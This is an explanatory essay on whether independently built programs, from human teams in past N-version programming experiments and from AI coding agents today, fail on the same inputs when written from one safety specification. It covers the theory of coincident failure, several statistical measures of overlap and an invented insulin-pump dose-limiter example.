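# Do independent AI coding agents given the same safety specification fail in the same places?

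## The question and the terms it needs

An AI coding agent writes a program from a written description. It creates files, runs the code, reads the error messages and revises until the result appears to work. Agents cost much less than programmers, so a company can give the same description to several agents and get a complete program from each. The question is whether those programs fail in the same places, meaning that they give wrong answers to the same inputs and lack the same protective checks.

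This question matters most for software meant to prevent harm, such as the code that stops a medical pump from delivering too much of a drug. Suppose five agents each write that code without seeing the others' work, and the five programs give identical answers on every test. That agreement is reassuring only if the agents err independently, which would make it unlikely that all five made the same mistake. If a sentence in the specification that misleads one agent usually misleads the others too, five matching programs are little better evidence of correctness than one.

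Agreement between programs is some evidence that they are correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a test on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming exercises, with programs from four language models. On 147 exercises, the four programs gave identical outputs on a shared set of about 25 inputs per exercise, and the agreed program passed separate tests 95.2% of the time. On the 17 exercises where the programs split, the figure was 52.9%. But these figures imply about seven wrong programs among the unanimous exercises and eight among the split ones, so someone who investigated only the disagreements would have missed nearly half of the errors.

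Safety engineers have already raised this worry about agents. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) responded to news of five programs built with language models from one 23,000-line specification. He noted that human programmers' shared errors are usually explained by their similar education, which leads them to make the same oversights, and suggested that language models may have a similar weakness. He hoped for more research before anyone claims that the technique is adequate for safety applications.

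### Agents, specifications and faults

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model that lets it read files, write code and run it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) uses the term in this sense, and its list of agents includes five that run different Anthropic models in the same harness, Claude Code. Different agents may therefore share a harness, or run the same model in different harnesses. Nobody can tell from the names alone which of these differences will make the agents' errors differ.

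A specification is the written description that an agent or a person builds a program from. A safety specification states what the program must prevent. A version is one complete program that one builder produces from the specification.

A fault is a defect in the code, and a failure is wrong behaviour on a particular input that results from a fault. A program can carry a fault for years without receiving the input that triggers it. An omission is a fault that consists of a missing check or safeguard. Omissions are hard to spot when reading code because there is no incorrect line to find. A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input.

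Counting failures requires an oracle, a reference program or test suite that determines the correct output. Ron and colleagues, for instance, wrote a reference program in Python and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output bits differed from the reference program's. Whoever writes an oracle usually works from the same specification that the versions implement.

That last point limits what any comparison can establish. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, set it out in a notation that follows earlier work by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Let R be what people actually need, S the specification, W the assumptions about the surroundings in which the program will run, and P the program. Sound development then requires two things:

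- S ∧ W ⊨ R: if the specification holds and the assumptions are true, people get what they need.
- P ⊨ S: the program satisfies the specification.

Comparing versions with one another, or with an oracle derived from S, gives evidence only about the second line. If the first line is false because S lacks a sentence that R needed, every version can satisfy S and still be dangerous.

### N-version programming

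The idea of building one program several times long predates language models. Hardware engineers protect against a broken component by installing several and taking the majority output. Copying a program doesn't give the same protection, because each copy contains the same faults. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a software counterpart called N-version programming, in which N teams work independently from one requirements document. All N versions run on every input, and a majority vote or some other rule combines their outputs. With three versions, two correct ones outvote a third that fails.

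The argument depends on separate teams making different mistakes. Ron and colleagues summarize the reliability model that Avizienis later developed, in which the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as the number of versions, N, grows, provided that each version seldom fails and the failures are independent. The temptation to use agreement in place of checking was already present in the 1980s, when Avizienis suggested that voting among versions that had not gone through verification testing might lower costs while raising reliability.

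Cost and evidence of shared failures held the method back. Derek Jones points out in the 2026 blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* that N independent versions cost about N times as much as one, and that after the 1980s interest stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, versions written by different programmers failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models have largely removed the cost obstacle. To find out whether they have also reduced shared failures, Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents.

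Developers can use multiple versions of a program in two ways, and the evidence bears on both. They can run all the versions permanently and let them vote, or they can compare the versions during development and ship one. A disagreement during development is useful because it prompts someone to check the specification. If all the versions make the same error, they don't disagree, so neither voting nor comparison catches it.

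### A dose limiter

The following example is invented and far simpler than a real device, but overdose, the hazard it is based on, is real. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) lists it first among the hazardous situations for a generic insulin pump.

A pump contains a dose limiter, a small program that receives each request for a dose and accepts or refuses it. The safety specification has two sentences:

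> Refuse any dose above 10 units.
>
> Refuse a dose within four hours of the last.

Three agents each build a version. The pump runs all three and delivers a dose only if at least two of them accept it.

The first way to fail is a coding mistake, where the sentence in the specification is clear but the code doesn't follow it. One version converts the dose to a whole number before comparing it with 10, so a request for 10.6 units becomes 10 and gets through.

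The second is a doubtful reading. Delivery takes half an hour, and the specification doesn't say whether the four hours run from the start of the last dose or from its end. If a dose runs from 08:00 to 08:30 and the next request arrives at 12:10, the four hours are over when counted from the start but have twenty minutes left when counted from the end. If the doctors who ordered the limiter meant the end, a version that counts from the start delivers a dose too early, and tests based on the same wrong reading would not reveal the error.

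The same model can interpret the same text differently on separate attempts. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, studied how language models translate clinical-trial criteria into formal code and found that two independent translations of the same text by the same model agreed only 59.3% of the time. Such variation is fairly helpful when outputs are compared or put to a vote, because the disagreement shows that the interpretation is in doubt. A sentence that every agent misreads in the same way is more dangerous because it produces no disagreement to detect.

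The third way to fail is by omission, and the limiter could have two omissions. A version with only the two stated checks accepts a request for −5 units, because −5 is not above 10, and what the pump's motor then does depends on code written by somebody else. A version could also keep the time of the last dose only in working memory. If a dose ends at 08:30 and a nurse changes the battery at 09:00, the record is lost, and at 09:05 the limiter accepts another full dose.

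An oracle would treat these two omissions differently. The second sentence of the specification plainly forbids the dose at 09:05, so a test suite that includes a restart will expose the fault. No sentence forbids a negative dose, so an oracle that follows the text literally would count accepting −5 units as correct, and the statistics would not include the defect.

Omissions also have more than one cause. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a study of security in generated code, separates cases where the model could not implement a protection from cases where it did not infer that the protection was required. Any current agent can write the one line that rejects a negative number, so the question that matters for the limiter is whether agents write it when nobody has asked for it.

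If only one version has one of these errors, the other two outvote it and refuse the 10.6 units, the early dose at 12:10, the negative dose or the dose after the battery change. If two or all three versions share the error, the vote does not mask it. With the doubtful reading, the vote can even overrule the only correct version, which happens when two versions count from the start and one from the end.

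This can happen even if the versions don't share a fault. After the dose that ended at 08:30 and the battery change at 09:00, a request arrives at 12:10. The first version has lost its record and accepts. The second kept its record but counts from the start of the dose, so it also accepts. The third correctly refuses and is outvoted two to one. A limiter can answer only "accept" or "refuse", so any two versions that fail on the same request give the same wrong answer and win the vote. Studies of the subject therefore count coincident failures and treat common causes as a separate question.

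*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on industrial control programs and found a case where a program and the checks written for it shared a misreading. The task was to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor signal confirmed that the receiver had the workpiece. The generated program took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready, and waited for it before opening the gripper. Because the signal could come only after the release, the gripper stayed shut. The same model had separately generated formal properties for checking the program, using the task description without access to the code. These properties contained the same misreading, so the program passed. The error stalled the machine but caused no accident. Kim and colleagues present the case as one mechanism and do not estimate how common it is.

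*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that adding reviewing agents cannot eliminate the risk when they all work from the same incomplete documents. That is clearly right for the negative dose if every reviewer checks only against the two sentences. It is less clear for the restart, because a reviewer with some experience of pumps might well think of it. How often agents think of such cases, and whether they think of the same ones, is an empirical question.

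### What nobody has tested directly

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have answered this question for safety specifications. Such a study would give several coding agents the same safety requirements and measure how much the omissions in their code overlap.

*PLCWorld* comes closest to answering this question. Its 100 task descriptions state safety constraints explicitly, six language models wrote three programs for each task, and a simulated plant ran the programs under 473 combinations of task and operating condition. Kim and colleagues report how often each model's programs broke a constraint, but not whether different models broke the same constraint under the same condition, which is the comparison needed here. The models also wrote each program in a single turn, without tools or a chance to run it, so they were not working as coding agents. Kahn and Hastings (2026),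 in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, counted which weaknesses appeared in the code of several models, but their prompts contained no security requirements.

An answer therefore has to come from three neighbouring bodies of evidence. Experiments in N-version programming, with people since 1986 and with AI in 2026, measure coincident failures directly, but they are most informative about coding mistakes because their specifications are mainly computational. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) chose contest-style problems partly because their precise wording and single correct behaviour leave little room for ambiguity. Ron and colleagues used a single specification, for a missile-launch decision, and caution that their results may not extend to long-running services that keep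 state. A dose limiter that has to remember the last dose is a small example of such a service.

Some studies of doubtful readings give models ambiguous requirements and record which interpretation they choose. For omissions, there are tests of security defects in generated code. Most of these tests score each model separately, so they are better at showing how often a safeguard is missing than whether several models omit the same one. They also concern attackers more than accidents, but many of the safeguards are the same type as the limiter's missing line, which would check that an input is within sensible bounds before the program acts on it.

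## What independent failure means and how it is measured

Two versions fail independently when the failure of one gives no clue to whether the other fails. Take versions A and B and an input drawn at random from those they will meet in use. Independence then means:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

If two versions fail independently and each fails on one input in a thousand, both should fail on one input in a million, so even independent versions should occasionally fail together. Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that versions that never failed on the same input would also be dependent, though an engineer would welcome that kind of dependence.

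Independent failure is different from independent development, which means that the builders didn't see each other's code or discuss the task. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the theory by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), early advocates of N-version programming tended to assume that independent development would lead to independent failure. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that it doesn't, except in a case that almost never arises.

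### Why separate builders fail together

The proof starts from the population of all programs that a given kind of builder might write from one specification. The difficulty function θ(x) is the share of that population that fails on input x. If a coding agent writes a thousand programs from the same specification in separate runs, θ(x) is roughly the share of those programs that fail on x.

1. Fix an input x and pick two versions separately at random. Neither choice affects the other, so both versions fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
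2. Nobody knows which input will come next, so average over all inputs, giving each a weight equal to how often it occurs. Write E for this average. One version fails with probability E[θ], and two versions both fail with probability E[θ²].
3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives the result:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

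The term (E[θ])² is the probability of joint failure under independence. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. So whenever some inputs are harder than others, versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their builders never communicate.

The effect can be very large. Suppose θ = 0.4 on the 1% of inputs that are hard and θ = 0.0001 on the rest. The table compares the figure predicted by assuming independence with the true figure for versions drawn from this population.

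| Event on a random input | If failures were independent | With these difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.41% | 0.41% |
| Two versions both fail | 0.0017% | 0.16% |
| At least two of three fail | 0.0050% | 0.35% |

Two versions fail together about 95 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three versions removes only a seventh of the failures, compared with nearly 99% under independence. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a failure suggests the input is hard. Here almost 98% of failures come from the hard inputs, so once one version has failed, the chance that another fails on the same input rises from 0.41% to 39%.

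Eckhardt and Lee worked through a milder case with invented difficulties, because nobody had data. No input had a difficulty above 0.10, and a single version failed on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the varying difficulties, it took seventeen versions.

On an input where θ is above one half, a majority vote fails more often than a single version. At θ = 0.6, a three-way vote fails 65% of the time. Adding versions moves the failure rate towards 100%, because most of the population fails on that input and a larger sample is more likely to have a failing majority.

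The theorem concerns the average pair of versions, so two particular versions may still fail on entirely separate inputs. Eckhardt and Lee compare drawing conclusions from one such pair to declaring a coin biased after two tosses. A low failure rate does not imply independence either, because only the variation in θ matters. Littlewood and colleagues raise the practical objection that estimating θ(x) would require many independently written programs, which no ordinary project has. Coding agents weaken that objection considerably, because another program costs so little.

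### Different methods of development

Eckhardt and Lee's model has a single population, so it describes builders who all work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different methods of development. One team might use another programming language, for instance, or another way of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. On a fixed input x both versions fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives:

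P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If there is only one method, the covariance equals Var(θ) and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

Two agents can have largely different weaknesses and still fail together far more often than independence predicts. If two agents have the difficulties used above, each has its own hard 1% of inputs. When these hard inputs are the same for both agents, joint failure is 95 times the independent prediction. When half are shared, it is still about 48 times the prediction, and when none are shared, it drops to a twentieth. Joint failure matches the prediction when the agents share one in a hundred of their hard inputs.

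Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. They expect mixed methods to beat a single method if the versions are equally reliable and the system is safe as long as one of two versions works. A pump that blocked a dose whenever either version rejected it would be such a system, at least for overdoses. The advantage doesn't always hold under majority voting. They note that one can construct cases in which a two-out-of-three vote among versions from three different methods does worse than a vote among three versions from the same method. The benefit of mixing methods can also be lost if one version is less reliable than the others.

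### Measures of overlap

An experiment produces a table with a row for each version and a column for each test, and each cell records a pass or a failure. Researchers summarise these tables in several ways that are easy to confuse.

Knight and Leveson counted K, the number of tests on which two or more versions failed, and compared it with the number that independence predicts. If the versions have failure rates p1 to pN, the chance that none fails on a given test is

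P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pN)

The chance P1 that exactly one version fails is the sum of P0 × pi / (1 − pi) over all the versions. What remains, Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1, is the chance of a coincident failure, so n tests should produce about n × Pmore of them. The z-statistic expresses the excess in standard deviations:

z = (K − n × Pmore) / √(n × Pmore × (1 − Pmore))

A z above 2.33 was enough for Knight and Leveson to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

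A large z rules out chance, but it is a poor measure of how strong the dependence is. Running ten times as many tests with the same failure rates roughly triples z. When Ron and colleagues split their agents' programs by programming language, each of the three groups had the same count, K = 419, yet z ranged from 81 to 253 because the expected count ranged from 24 down to 2.7. The observed and expected counts together are more informative than z. K also gives equal weight to a test that two versions fail and a test that eight fail, and it doesn't identify which versions failed together.

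For pairs of versions Ron and colleagues used φ, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two pass/fail records. If pAB is the share of tests that both versions fail, then

φ = (pAB − pA × pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

φ is 1 when two versions have identical failure records and 0 when their failures are independent. It is undefined for any pair in which at least one version never fails, because the denominator is zero. This left 615 of the 761 cross-language pairs in the agents' experiment without a value, so the distribution of φ covers only pairs in which both versions failed at least once.

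When failures are rare, φ can fall only slightly below zero. Two versions that each fail on 100 of a million tests have a φ of −0.0001 even if they never fail on the same test. φ also stays well below 1 when one version fails much more often than the other, even if the first fails on every test that the second fails on. Knight and Leveson describe a geometrical oversight that made one version fail on 231 tests and another on 37 of the same tests. Counting only those failures, φ would be 0.4.

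Nogueira and colleagues start from the number of failures. If versions i and j fail Fi and Fj of T tests, and the failures fall on tests at random, the expected overlap is Fi × Fj / T. They compare the observed overlap Oij with this figure, using the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how far two random subsets overlap:

Zij = (Oij − FiFj/T) / √(FiFj(T − Fi)(T − Fj) / (T²(T − 1)))

Suppose one version fails 10 of 100 tests and another fails 20. If they fail independently, the expected number of shared failures is 2. If they share 8, Z is about 5 and φ is 0.5. Z always equals φ × √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so either measure can be calculated from the other if T is known. Z has the same weakness as Knight and Leveson's statistic, which is that it grows with the number of tests even when φ stays the same. With 10,000 tests, a φ of 0.5 would give a Z of 50.

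Placing failures at random treats all tests as equally hard, a condition Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely to hold. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that tests differ in difficulty, so they score ordinary tests and edge cases separately. This accounts for the difference in difficulty between the two groups but not for differences within each group.

Raw agreement between answers needs a correction for chance too. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just by both being right. A measure called error consistency allows for this. It takes the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, c_obs, and compares it with the share expected from their accuracies a1 and a2:

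c_exp = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2)

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If the two models with 90% accuracy failed independently, their expected agreement (c_exp) would be 82%, so an observed agreement of 91% gives an error consistency of k = 0.5. Error consistency, like φ and Z, counts two wrong answers as a match even when they differ.

Whether failed versions give the same wrong answer matters when a program can be wrong in many ways. If the right dose is 5 units and three versions compute 4, 7 and 9, all three have failed, but no answer has a majority, so the system can raise an alarm. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of agreement with multiple-choice questions. It takes the questions that two models both got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong option. With three wrong options, random choice would produce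 a match a third of the time. Leaving out correct answers prevents two accurate models from looking alike merely because they are accurate.

The measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong, and random choice is too low a baseline if one wrong option is more tempting than the others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) use the other models in their study to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are, then subtract that effect. This is a sensible way to find out whether one pair of models is more alike than most, but it can hide shared errors that matter for safety. A wrong answer that attracts every model becomes part of the baseline, so a pair that nearly always makes the same error can score close to zero.

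The dose limiter can only accept or refuse, so two versions that are both wrong on an input always give the same wrong answer, and that match is not evidence of a common cause. If the programs produced whole treatment schedules instead, two wrong outputs would very rarely match by chance, so a match would strongly suggest a common cause.

A critic objected that Knight and Leveson had counted a system failure whenever a majority of versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a system which produces no result has not done its job. That is surely right for software that has to keep an aircraft flying. But a pump that can stop and alert a nurse has a safer option when its versions disagree, so it is worth recording whether their wrong outputs match.

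### A high base rate without dependence

Even independent failures will usually coincide if each agent fails nearly every time. Suppose each of five agents omits the check for negative doses with probability 0.98, independently of the others. All five then omit it with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Because the omissions are independent, a researcher who repeated the exercise many times would find a φ close to zero.

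A majority vote still doesn't help here, because a single agent includes the check once in 50 attempts and a majority of the five agents include it only about once in 13,000.

The base rate is how often a single version fails or omits something. Dependence is the difference between how often versions fail together and how often they would if they failed independently at their base rates. It matters most when the base rate is low, because independent versions would then rarely fail together. At a base rate of 0.98, two independent versions would already share the omission 96% of the time, so dependence can add little. A study of missing safeguards therefore has to report how often all the versions lack each one, because readers could take a low correlation coefficient to mean that five programs are diverse even when all of them lack the same safeguard.

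### Requirements in place of inputs

Eckhardt and Lee's derivation still holds if the input x is replaced by a safeguard r, drawn at random from a list of those the program needs. If θ(r) is the probability that a randomly chosen version omits r, then the probability that two versions both omit it is again (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Suppose agents omit each of ten safeguards on a list of 100 with probability 0.98, and each of the other ninety with probability 0.02. A version then lacks 11.6 safeguards on average. If omissions were independent across the list, two versions would have 1.3 missing safeguards in common on average, but the formula gives 9.6. Someone who compared the two versions' lists would find a φ of about 0.8 and strongly reject independence, although examining one safeguard at a time over many runs would show no dependence.

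Both would be right, because the dependence across the list comes entirely from the difference in base rates between the ten safeguards and the ninety. The separate base rates are more useful to a designer than the overall correlation because they show where voting can help. Voting among five versions would correct almost every omission among the ninety but almost none among the ten.

The analogy has limits. Inputs can be weighted by how often they reach a pump, but safeguards have no such frequency, so a researcher has to decide whether the check for negative doses counts as much as the record that survives a battery change. Someone also has to write the list of safeguards, and splitting one into three changes every average. Random inputs drawn from normal use might never include a negative dose, so finding that the check is missing takes a deliberate test or a reading of the code.

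### Coincident failures and shared mistakes

Differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make failures dependent, so rejecting independence does not by itself show that the builders made the same mistake. An input can be hard for several reasons at once. For example, two versions of the dose limiter wrongly accepted the 12:10 request because of unrelated faults.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment with real programs, many of the faults behind coincident failures seemed unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, but apparently different errors also caused correlated failures, because certain special inputs were troublesome in several parts of the solution. *Software reliability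 experiments data analysis and investigation*, an analysis of 20 redundant programs, also found that conceptually unrelated errors had caused coincident failures.

Programmers can also make the same mistake in versions that rarely fail together. Four of Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves. The shortcut is valid in exact arithmetic, but a computer's limited precision makes it go wrong in borderline cases. It caused 71 to 206 failures in each of the four versions, but made versions fail together on only eight tests out of a million. A statistic based on overlap would barely reflect this mistake.

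The cause makes no difference to a vote, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent the failures. If several agents misread the same sentence, rewriting it may correct all of them. If they make unrelated errors on one awkward kind of input, testing that kind of input more thoroughly is the better remedy. Telling these cases apart requires reading the code, so Nogueira and colleagues inspected faults by hand as well as computing scores. Two versions that omit the same check have the same fault by definition, though the reasons may differ. One agent may never have thought of negative doses, while another assumed that the calling program would reject them.

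## What happened when people built from one specification

Before 1986, nobody had properly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In two earlier studies, researchers had accepted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it, which hides any error the programs share. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. They then compared every output with that of a separate reference program.

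### The Launch Interceptor program

The problem came from an aerospace company and concerns an imaginary missile defence system. The program receives between 2 and 100 points on a plane, which represent radar echoes, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It works in four steps:

1. It evaluates 15 geometric conditions. The first is true if at least one pair of consecutive points lies further apart than a given length. The second is true if at least one set of three consecutive points doesn't fit inside a circle of a given radius. The others involve angles, triangles, quadrants and points separated by gaps.
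2. It combines the conditions in pairs. A 15 × 15 matrix of settings gives AND, OR or "not used" for each pair, and the program writes the results into a second 15 × 15 matrix. An unused pair counts as true.
3. It fills in a list of 15 values, one for each condition. A further input states which conditions matter for this launch. A value is true if its condition doesn't matter, or if every entry in that condition's row of the second matrix is true.
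4. It launches only if all 15 values are true.

Each test produced 241 true-or-false results: 225 in a matrix, 15 in a list and the launch decision. A program failed a test if it got any result wrong or crashed.

The specification said not to check for bad inputs, because the calling program would guarantee that inputs were complete and within range. It also said that nothing carried over from one call to the next. Under those instructions, the dose limiter's two omissions, the unchecked negative dose and the lost record of the last dose, could not count as errors, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether people forget the same safeguards of that kind.

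Another research group had already used the problem and run into ambiguities, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before handing it out. The students worked separately, sent their questions by email and received 15 worked examples. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, which Knight and Leveson equated to about twenty years of service, assuming one unusual radar event every ten minutes.

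### How often the versions failed together

Individually, the programs were very reliable, with an average failure rate of about 0.07%. Six never failed, and the other 21 failed on between 2 and 9,656 of the million tests. One version produced half of all the failures. Ron and colleagues refer to 24 versions with failures, but the original table lists 21, and a separate count of faults gives zero for the six that never failed.

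Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. In *Reliability via N-version programming?*, Jones calculates that independent versions with the same failure rates would have failed together on about 127. The z-statistic was 100.51, far above the threshold of 2.33 for rejecting independence.

| Versions failing on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
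| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The counts imply that about four in five individual failures still occurred on tests that every other version passed. But one Virginia version failed 323 tests, and one Irvine version also failed all of them. Another Virginia version failed 71 tests, and two Irvine versions also failed all 71. Every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, although they had thought that students at the same university might make similar mistakes because of their similar training.

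### The faults behind the shared failures

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some of the others were simple mistakes. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, which caused 607 failures. Another typed the wrong index in a function call and caused 1,297.

The shared faults were subtler. The program must check whether three points lie on a straight line, which it can do from the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is either 180 degrees or zero. More than one programmer left out one of these two cases, which is an omission in a calculation rather than a missing safeguard.

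In their 1990 analysis, Brilliant and colleagues took the equivalent errors as a sign that some parts of the problem were harder than others. This fits the programmers' answers to a questionnaire, in which they named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Brilliant and colleagues also concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent correlated failures.

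The unrelated errors that caused failures on the same inputs are harder to explain, but the program's structure may be part of the reason. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an effect called error masking, found in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. One output was true if any of several conditions was true. If a version wrongly computed one condition as false, the error affected the output only when all the other conditions were false.

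Suppose the correct output is false on 5% of inputs, and internal errors are visible only on those inputs. Two versions each make an internal error on 1% of inputs, independently of each other and of everything else, so each visibly fails on 0.05% of inputs. If the visible failures were also independent, both versions would fail together on 0.000025% of inputs. The true figure is 0.0005%, twenty times higher, because both versions' visible failures fall within the same 5% of inputs. In general, the joint failure rate is about 1/P₀ times what independence would predict, where P₀ is the probability that the correct output is false.

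The Launch Interceptor specification is full of such conditions, because each one tests whether *at least one* set of points meets a criterion. Bishop reports that masking could raise joint failures there by a factor of ten to a hundred, and he suggests that the program may be close to a worst case. This is a good reason not to assume that other software would show the tenfold excess found in 1986, or the excess found in any repetition that uses the same specification. But safety software often has conditions of this kind. The dose limiter refuses a request that fails either of its two checks, so if a request for 10.6 units also comes too early, the timing check will refuse it even when the dose check is faulty.

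Accounts differ on how far the specification was to blame. Knight and Leveson wrote that none of the common faults involved ambiguity, inconsistency or deficiency in it. In a 2026 message to a system-safety mailing list, Steve Tockey points out that the most common defects in the 1990 analysis included boundary cases that the specification had not spelled out, and he blames the specification for those.

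Both positions can be true of a fault like the straight-line one. The programs violated the specification, because the correct answer follows from its text, but a sentence mentioning the special case would probably have prevented the fault. The same is true of the dose limiter losing its record after a battery change.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and several of his former students criticised the experiment for years. In 1990 Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

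The critics complained that the builders were students doing a class assignment, whereas Avizienis's group at UCLA had paid its students a full-time salary for a summer. Knight and Leveson replied that all the university experiments had used students, and that they could not see how pay or two extra weeks would make errors less alike. Faults written by one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience caused failures that correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none. Knight and Leveson thought students might even err more randomly than professionals, but this was a guess because they had no comparison to support it.

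Avizienis also called the programming process casual and said it lacked proper rules for isolating the programmers. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method his group had published and that some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart. Their versions failed 0.07% of the time on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that UCLA might have picked difficult inputs.

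They in turn criticized UCLA's later flight-control study because its 64-page specification prescribed so many of the algorithms and data structures that, in their view, the programs could hardly differ. If they are right, adding detail to a specification removes some ambiguity but also some of the diversity that N-version programming depends on.

A third objection was that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure was inadequate for life-critical software, but said that the programmers had already tested their own programs and that the 200 tests were only meant to screen out unsuitable ones. They also doubted that more testing would have changed the result. In a study of eight versions by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. People who write tests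 may well overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

The critics' most direct claim was that they had obtained different results. Among the 82 faults that the UCLA flight-control teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, not faults, so a count of identical faults cannot settle whether failures coincide. This objection is decisive because unrelated faults can also cause coincident failures. As far as Knight and Leveson could find, nobody had tested the UCLA versions for independence.

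### Later experiments

NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored a larger experiment in 1985, which David Eckhardt and colleagues analysed in 1991 in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Twenty two-person teams of graduate students at four universities wrote programs to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might have failed. The versions went through about 1,270 tests, then a final round of about 920,000. Again the failures were not independent, and up to eight versions failed on the same test.

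Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of the specification, which was still changing while the teams worked. According to Bishop, the teams asked an average of 150 questions each about it. Two different faults also caused bursts of joint failures, because both were in the module that detects broken sensors and both tended to show up when a sensor's status changed.

In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk compared these versions with 34 that teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote for the same task in 2002. The Hong Kong teams had a corrected specification, and their programs had to pass 1,200 tests before the final 100,000. Thirty versions never failed. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, all between two versions.

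If those four versions had failed independently, their failure rates would have produced about 63 coincident failures, and the observed total was no higher than that. This is encouraging, but it depends on four faulty programs, one of which contained intermediate results hard-coded to match a particular test.

Cai and colleagues estimate that a vote among three of the Hong Kong versions would fail 900 to 20,000 times less often than a single version. They made a counting error, dividing the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three as if each failing pair belonged to only one group. Each pair belongs to 32 groups, and correcting for this still gives a large average improvement of about 460 times.

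The faults that testers removed earlier were much less varied. In Hong Kong, 13 of the 34 teams made the same kind of error in setting the display mode, in a part of the program that Cai and colleagues describe as comparatively simple. Eleven of the NASA teams left out a step that trims each sensor reading to 12 bits, and so did four of the Hong Kong teams seventeen years later. Testers found this fault because the tests covered it. Of all the faults in these experiments, it comes closest to a shared missing safeguard, since the step prepares an input before the program uses it.

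### Faults that begin in the specification

Testing is much better at removing coding mistakes than misreadings of the specification. Bishop reports 104 faults in KFK, an experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program. Twelve of them came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only two of those 12, so 10 of the 18 remaining faults came from the specification.

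Knight and Leveson suggested in 1986 that compilers and tests might catch the faults unique to one program and miss those that several programs share. If so, well-tested programs can have few faults and still share a large proportion of them.

The clearest case is the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), in which experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program from the same specification. Every fault found by comparing the finished programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements, not from coding or design. Because the teams interpreted the requirements differently, five of these faults appeared in only one version, which the other two could outvote. The other two faults each appeared in two versions, which could outvote the third.

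PODS also produced a fault that no vote among the final programs would have caught. These programs, which researchers had believed to be perfect, shared an error caused by an incorrect acceptance test. The researchers found it when they later compared the programs with new versions. Builders who revise their programs to pass the same incorrect test can all introduce the same fault.

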